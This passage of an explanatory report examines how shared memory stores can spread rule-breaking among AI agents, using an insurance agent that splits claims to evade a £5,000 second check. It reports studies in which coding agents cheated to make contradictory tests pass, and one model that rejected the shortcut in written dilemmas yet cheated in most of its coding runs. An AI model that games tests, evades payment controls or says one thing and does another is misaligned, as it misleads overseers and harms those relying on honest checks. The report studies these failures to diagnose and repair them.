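| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97 | 75 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 100 | 0 |

For the last column, Ozer and Nti told the agent that the specification took priority and that it should leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict. They added that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. No model cheated in any of the 280 runs, and in 279 the agent left the test failing and reported it. Without this guidance, the five models that cheated did so in 88% of matching runs. Repeated criticism for earlier failures made no difference once the priority was clear.

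Ozer and Nti conclude that the models could act honestly but resolved the conflict differently when nobody had told them which requirement took priority. The Claude models chose the specification, and the others mostly chose the test results. This difference still matters because employers can't foresee every conflict, so it helps to know which way a model leans when its instructions don't cover one. But seeing only one column could mislead a reader, since the first might make five of the models look dishonest and the last might make all seven look equally safe.

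The added text set a priority, described exactly what to do and removed the penalty for a failing test. Any one of these might have been enough by itself. The researchers added this condition after seeing their first results. The auditor's presence affected some models much more than others, just as a colleague's message had mainly affected models that were still undecided.

What the models said they would do did not reliably predict what they did in the experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, but cheated in 86% of its coding runs.

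A team's notes could clarify an unclear instruction in the same way. A note saying "If a test contradicts the specification, leave it failing" would support honest work, while "We always get the tests green before release" might encourage the agent to cheat. Ozer and Nti put their guidance in the task instructions, so it is not yet known whether it works as well from a memory store. An experimenter could test this just by moving the guidance from the instructions to the memory store.

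### Self-written notes, lasting targets and rare violations

A memory swap is hardest to interpret when the model wrote the notes itself. If model 1 wrote team A's store, some of the 58 points attributed to the store may reflect which details model 1 recorded. Alisch and colleagues face this problem because an agent's persona influenced what went into its memory, and Liang and colleagues face it in their cheating test. The solution is to have both models work for the same team, save notes on the same jobs and then read each other's notes. If both models break the rule with model 1's notes and neither does with model 2's, the difference comes from what each model wrote down.

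A store can also influence which notes are added later. Read-only copies make a comparison fair, but they also prevent the agent from learning anything new during the test, so the test measures only the store's immediate effect. If the insurance company deletes the notes about splitting but keeps its daily target, a test the next morning can't show whether the agent will start splitting again.

To separate the effect of the notes from that of the target, the company would have to run each model with each store, with and without the target, or eight combinations for two models and two stores. It should freeze the stores in one set of runs and let the agents save notes for several weeks in another. If splitting stops when the notes are removed and returns only where the target remains, the target is recreating the practice. If splitting persists without the target as long as the old notes are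 there, the notes are preserving it.

Detecting rare violations requires far more runs than most of these experiments had. With 100 runs for each combination in the invented swap, model 2 would break the rule on average about five times with team A's store and once with team B's, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The company would need roughly 280 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Finding no violations also doesn't show that the rate is zero. Ozer and Nti's 280 runs without cheating are compatible with an average rate of up to about 1%, and the 40 runs for any single model are compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

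Researchers often deal with rare bad behaviour by altering a scenario until it appears. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this can lead researchers to identify false causes. Suppose the claims agent splits 10% of large claims at random, whatever its notes contain. An auditor runs 400 claims with the notes, picks out the 40 that the agent split, and runs those 40 again without the notes. The agent now splits about four. The notes had no effect, but removing them seems to have cut the rate from 100% to 10% because the auditor selected only claims that the agent had split in the first run. Running the same 40 claims again with the notes would also produce about four splits.

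## What to repair and who is answerable

The insurance company may need to stop its agent from splitting claims before it can run a full set of experiments. It could replace or retrain the model, correct the memory store, or change the daily target. Each repair addresses a different possible cause of the splitting, and what happens afterwards is evidence about which cause was responsible.

### What each repair predicts

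| Main cause | Matching repair | What happens if the company only deletes the note |
|---|---|---|
| The model tends to evade checks | Replace or retrain the model | Splitting continues or soon resumes, and also turns up in teams with sound targets |
| The store holds a bad note | Delete or correct the note | Splitting stops and stays away |
| The target rewards splitting | Stop judging the team by claims closed per day | Splitting stops for a while, then returns when the agent finds again that it pays |

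Deleting the note is usually the easiest repair, so a company will probably try it first. If a similar note reappears, the target may be leading the agent to write it, or the agent may be copying the split claims still in the database. To find the cause, the company could run one copy of the agent with the target but not the old claims, and another with the old claims but not the target.

If agents in teams with sound targets also split claims, the company should suspect the model, but only after checking that those teams have separate memory stores. This check is needed because the travel claims agent had no daily target and still split claims after reading the claims team's note. If the splitting does not return after the deletion, correcting the store was enough.

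The company may have to wait a long time to be sure that deleting the notes has worked. In the worked model of the same-day target, each round multiplied the odds of splitting by 1.1875. If the company deletes every note and the model splits 2% of large claims without them, the rate after five rounds is only 4.6%, so the deletion appears to have worked, but splitting becomes the majority practice again after 23 rounds. Researchers have also neglected the question of whether deleted material comes back over time. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for removing information from models and agents, points out that an audit of what agents still revealed after a deletion did not test for this.

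These signs can mislead when two causes act together. If the target and the old claims are each enough to bring the practice back, removing either one alone changes nothing:

| | Old claims available | Old claims hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Daily target kept | Splitting returns | Splitting returns |
| Daily target dropped | Splitting returns | Splitting stays away |

A manager who dropped the target, saw splitting return and concluded that the target was harmless would be wrong.

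Some practices occur only when two causes are present, such as a daily target and a model that readily bends rules to meet it. Changing either would stop the practice, so a company could mistake whichever it changed first for the only cause. If it replaced the model but kept the target, the practice could return with the next model that responds to targets in the same way.

### Why a deleted note may still be there

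A deleted note can also seem to return because copies of it remain. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) explains that copies build up because a model writes new notes partly from older ones. In one run, a model produced 967 notes from 2,795 conversation turns. The store doesn't track when a new summary repeats a detail from an older one, so deleting the original leaves the copy. Backups also keep deleted notes, and one version of the memory system Mem0 wrote the text of a deleted note into a history table.

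*MemCut* (2026) measured how many of 456 deleted facts could still be worked out from the remaining records. Removing the message that disclosed a fact, and everything derived from that message, still left 85% to 99% of the facts recoverable from indirect evidence. When the software searched for related records and deleted up to ten, the figure was 48% to 86%. Having a language model choose what to delete lowered it to 39% to 76%. Similarly, an agent that has lost the note about splitting could work out the practice from pairs of claims just under £5,000.

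Telling an agent to forget often has no effect. According to *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), the request never reaches the store in most memory systems, and some save it as another message. Agents can also forget too much. In 81 cases, one model with the whole conversation in its context failed to use information it should have kept, and in 66 of them it gave a blanket reply that it did not have the information.

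Repair works better when software tracks which steps depend on each record. In *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting a stored record from a running agent had no effect, because the agent's summary, plan and cached text still contained it. Redoing only the steps that had depended on the record removed every leak and used 133 tokens, compared with 1,235 for a full reset.

An agent can avoid part of the problem by re-reading the source each time. If it opens the claims policy before each large claim, it will see a new limit as soon as the company publishes it. In *When Evidence Changes*, Chu (2026) had two small models list patients' medication from hospital records, then withdrew a record as misfiled. No system listed the withdrawn drug in 288 uses, which mainly confirms that the software had removed the record and everything derived from it. With short records, re-reading the current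 documents cost at most half as much as any of the memory systems. Re-reading doesn't work for a team's unwritten habits, which have no official document.

Ding and colleagues found that research on agents with lasting memory focuses more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it. They describe rollback as the rarest capability. It means restoring an earlier state and undoing the effects of an error.

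### Provenance, expiry and outside review

Provenance records make a correction easier to complete. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory that several agents share, records each entry's owner, who may see it, which earlier entries it came from and, optionally, how far to trust it. With links to earlier entries, the company could trace the travel agent's note to the claims team's note, and that note to Dana's remark about the absent checker.

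But a traceable note can still be wrong. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of an authentic booking confirmation that remains traceable after the booking is cancelled. Dana did suggest splitting claims, but only until Monday, and she may not have had the authority to suggest it. Provenance gives a reviewer the facts needed to determine whether her suggestion has expired and whether she had that authority. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance methods, still lists recovery from contaminated memory as an open problem.

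Expiry removes notes without anyone having to judge them. Copilot's memories expire after 28 days, and GitHub also lets repository owners review and delete them earlier. But because agents renew useful entries, this kind of expiry favours whatever a team does often. The claims agent uses its splitting note every day, so the note would never expire, while a sound note about floods could lapse before the next one. An end date on a permission, such as the manager's one-week exception, would work better because use doesn't extend it.

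Some notes need a person's judgement. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that software should decide whether to add, merge, replace, quarantine or reject each new note, rather than append them all. A quarantined note stays out of use until someone examines it. A reviewer from the claims team may approve the note about splitting because everyone around her works that way. A compliance officer is more likely to recognize the £5,000 limit, but less likely to know that a burst pipe and a burglary on one form are properly two claims. An outside reviewer would therefore need to ask the handlers what a note is for. None of these studies measured how well outside review works on agents' notes, so the case for it rests mostly on research into human misconduct.

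### What a filter keeps out

Reviewers can't read every note, so a company might also use software to filter which ones reach the agent. Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, tested two such filters. For each request, a language model reads all the retrieved memories together and labels them, for example as a belief or a current preference. Fixed code then selects what the agent sees based on the labels. One filter handles whole entries, while the other splits them into separate statements, so that "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" becomes a preference and a factual claim.

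The main test used 1,200 cases. The agent failed in 46.2% without a filter, compared with 39.5% and 37.4% with the two filters. The filters helped most on factual questions where a user's stored preference might distort the answer. The second filter reduced failures on those questions from 45.2% to 20.4%. A third filter, which selected memories by their relevance to the request, made no difference on them because the misleading memories were relevant, just as a note about splitting large claims is relevant to every large claim.

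The filters helped much less when a memory contradicted evidence in front of the agent. The memory still misled the agent in 84% to 85% of those cases, compared with 91.7% without a filter and none without memory. Both filters also removed useful memories. The agent failed to use an appropriate preference in 14.7% of cases without a filter, 22.3% with the first filter and 20.0% with the second. The second filter met neither of the requirements Liu and Ding had set for it in advance, which were an overall improvement of at least ten points and an accuracy loss of no more than three points on any task.

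Their memories concerned personal preferences, so the figures don't apply directly to team norms, but a team would face the same trade-off. For example, if ten of the 200 notes in a memory store recommend a breach, a filter that blocks 80% of the bad notes and 10% of the good ones removes eight bad notes and 19 good ones. Those 19 could include local knowledge that no manual contains, such as which surveyor answers the phone at weekends. Quarantine limits this loss because a reviewer can restore a good note.

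### Rules that software enforces

A company can also move a rule out of the text and into software that blocks the forbidden action. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, compared security rules in public CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls. Those controls could enforce only a small minority of the rules without extra code. An enforceable rule looks the same in the file as one that depends on the model's judgement, so developers get no sign of the difference when they write a rule.

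In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave coding agents a one-page rules file and put a software gate in front of some forbidden actions. The gate blocked every forbidden request that reached it, while the file was advisory. The agents attempted too few forbidden actions to show whether the file reduced such attempts. One agent did much worse on its tasks when it followed a rule in the file that conflicted with them.

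For the claims team, this could be a payment system that rejects a second entry for the same loss. It would work only if the software could distinguish one loss from two. A crude version would also block legitimate separate entries for a burst pipe and a burglary. The daily target would also remain, and the agent might find another way to meet it, as agents in Sugiura and colleagues' coffee market did under tighter accounting rules.

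### Correcting an error that many agents have read

In August 2026 the Chinese technology company Tencent released a test version of Team Memory, which gives a team's agents one shared store. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes four types of content: chat history, procedures drawn from finished work, documents rewritten as linked pages, and an index of the team's code. An item may be visible to its owner, to the whole team, to selected users and agents, or to one agent. New items are private by default, so someone has to decide to share them.

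Tencent's documentation covers who owns an item, which version is current and what its status is. It does not describe how to correct or expire a fact that other agents have already read and reused, or how to resolve a conflict between two agents' memories. Users raised this problem within hours of the launch. One, Blake Murphy, wrote that a wrong fact now spreads "to every teammate's agent instead of just yours". In Tencent's system, procedures are reviewed before a team shares them, which could catch some errors. But a remark like Dana's could enter as chat history, which holds preferences and past decisions, rather than as a procedure.

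If the insurance company used such a system, correcting the note about splitting would help only the agents that read it afterwards. The travel agent would still have the note it wrote after reading the old version. To finish the correction, the company would need to know which agents had read the old version, what they wrote as a result and which claims they handled while relying on it. It would also have to reopen the claims it paid without a second check, because changing the store would not reopen them.

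### Bad apples and bad barrels

The best place to make a repair doesn't necessarily show who should answer for the damage. Even if deleting one note is enough to fix the problem, the manager who set the daily target may still have to answer for the damage.

Researchers have long asked whether workplace misconduct comes from bad people ("bad apples") or bad organizations ("bad barrels"). In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño combined more than 30 years of studies and found that unethical choices have many causes, including the individual, the organization and the moral issue itself. They called for research that examines these causes together. The issue itself matters in the claims team's case because splitting a claim has no visible victim, so a handler or an agent may not see it as a moral question.

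Several factors also predicted people's behavior better than they predicted people's stated intentions. Kish-Gephart and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that some unethical acts come more from impulse than from calculation. The company should therefore treat a handler's statement that she would never evade a check as cautiously as it would treat the same statement from an agent.

Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand explain how misconduct comes to seem normal. The University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual* summarizes their account using the case of a large US pharmacy. The pharmacy found that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, was wrongly denying 10% of its claims and not correcting the errors. An official decided to recover the money by submitting every tenth claim twice. The practice continued long after the official had left, and the clerk who typed the duplicates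 did not know why she was doing it.

Three processes sustain such practices:

- Institutionalization makes the act part of the routine, often divided among people who each see only one step.
- Rationalization supplies an excuse that the group accepts, such as the pharmacy's belief that it took only what Medicare owed it.
- Socialization teaches newcomers to take part.

Ashforth and Anand argue that all three must be present for corruption to last. Without socialization, it would end when the people who began it left. A memory store makes socialization much easier. Veterans have to persuade a new employee, who may object or resign, but a new agent receives the practice as soon as the software loads the file. The agent also receives an excuse for the practice in the words "so they go through without delay".

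Ashforth and Anand conclude, in a passage quoted by organism.earth, that once misconduct has become normal, "the barrel itself must be repaired". They recommend holding people at every level accountable for how they reach their results, along with audits, confidential advice and an independent ombudsman. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a dissertation based on a meta-analysis, found that written codes improved ethical decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement of the codes and support from senior managers.

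### "Corporate culture" in Australian law

Criminal law usually looks for a guilty mind, which is hard to find in a company whose staff each know only part of what is happening. Section 12.3 of Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code offers one answer. If an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, a court must attribute that state of mind to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorized or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can prove this in four ways:

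1. The board committed the offence, or authorized or permitted it.
2. A senior manager did so, unless the company shows that it took proper care to prevent this.
3. The company had a culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach.
4. The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance.

The section defines corporate culture as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company as a whole or in the part of it where the events happened. A single team's culture can therefore count as corporate culture. Courts may also consider whether the employee who committed the offence reasonably believed that a senior manager would have permitted it.

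Lawyers disagree about whether a human being must also have been at fault. Eric Colvin, a law professor, argues that a company can be at fault because of its culture even if no individual was. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, the government's guide to the section, rejects this reading because it would blur the distinction between intention and negligence. According to the guide, a human agent of the company must have acted with intention, knowledge or recklessness before a court can attribute that fault to the company.

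AI agents make this disagreement more important. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Division 12*, an overview of the surrounding provisions, a company can commit most offences only through a human agent. Splitting claims breaks only the insurer's own policy, so section 12.3 would not apply to it. But an Australian insurer's AI agent might follow a team note and send false figures to a federal regulator. If no employee knew, there would be no fault to attribute to the company under the guide's reading, but under Colvin's, a court might be able to find that fault in the team's practices.

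Elise Bant's *Catching the corporate conscience* proposes another way to locate a company's state of mind, which is to look at the systems and policies the company uses. A daily target and a memory store full of notes about meeting it are parts of such a system, so on this model they could bear directly on what the company intended.

Australia has also created an offence that depends less on culture. Best Lawyers reports that companies have been liable since September 2024 for failing to prevent the bribery of a foreign public official, a change made because earlier law had proved too difficult to use.

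### Stored notes as evidence of what a firm tolerated

Under the government's guide, prosecutors are expected to use evidence that a company's "unwritten rules" permitted a breach, whatever its official policies required. Agents' notes could be unusually good evidence of this, because they put such rules in writing, often with a date.

A note can also overstate what a company tolerated. The claims agent might have inferred the practice from a few old records, or a merge might have turned Dana's suggestion into "the team splits large claims". Managers may never have read either version. A court would learn more from a note that a supervisor wrote or approved, or one that the company kept after an auditor objected. Several notes with separate origins would be better evidence than several copies of one remark.

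Repair can destroy this evidence. If the company deletes every note about splitting as soon as it discovers the problem, nobody can later find out who wrote them or test another model with them. Before making changes, it should save a read-only copy of the store and the record of who used it, and keep that copy away from working agents. It would have to weigh keeping the copy against any duty to erase customers' personal data.

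The prospect of such evidence may also affect what people write. Virgil Maro, another commenter on Tencent's launch, pointed out that someone has to decide "what never gets written down". A team that fears an investigation could explain the practice to its agents anew in each session and keep it out of the store.

### Two ways to pass on the blame

The insurance company might announce that its AI malfunctioned, switch to another model, and keep both the target and the notes. That explanation would be hard to accept if the same model sends the motor team's claims for their second check, or if other models also split claims when given the claims team's store. The company set the target and the £5,000 limit, and it could have read the notes at any time.

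The model's developer shares responsibility, even though customers are responsible for what they write. In Liu and colleagues' customer service cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never followed the misleading memories that swayed the other ten models, so resisting them was possible. When Liu and Ding gave four models the same filtered memories, the models brought them into unrelated topics at rates ranging from 4% to 70%. A developer can test for this weakness before selling a model and can train the model to resist, which customers usually cannot do.

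How much the developer could have prevented depends on whether the note openly mentions evading a control. If it mentions only delay, as the nine-word note does, the model would need the insurer's payment limits to detect the problem, and a developer has no way of knowing them. The insurer knows those limits in either case.

In the invented memory swap, rule-breaking was common only when model 1 had team A's notes. Both the company and the developer are answerable for it, because the company chose to combine this model with these notes and the developer sold a model that follows them so readily. The notes' small effect on another model doesn't excuse the company, and the model's good behavior with another team's notes doesn't excuse the developer. An investigator would need evidence from both, because the company usually holds the notes and logs and the developer holds its own test results.
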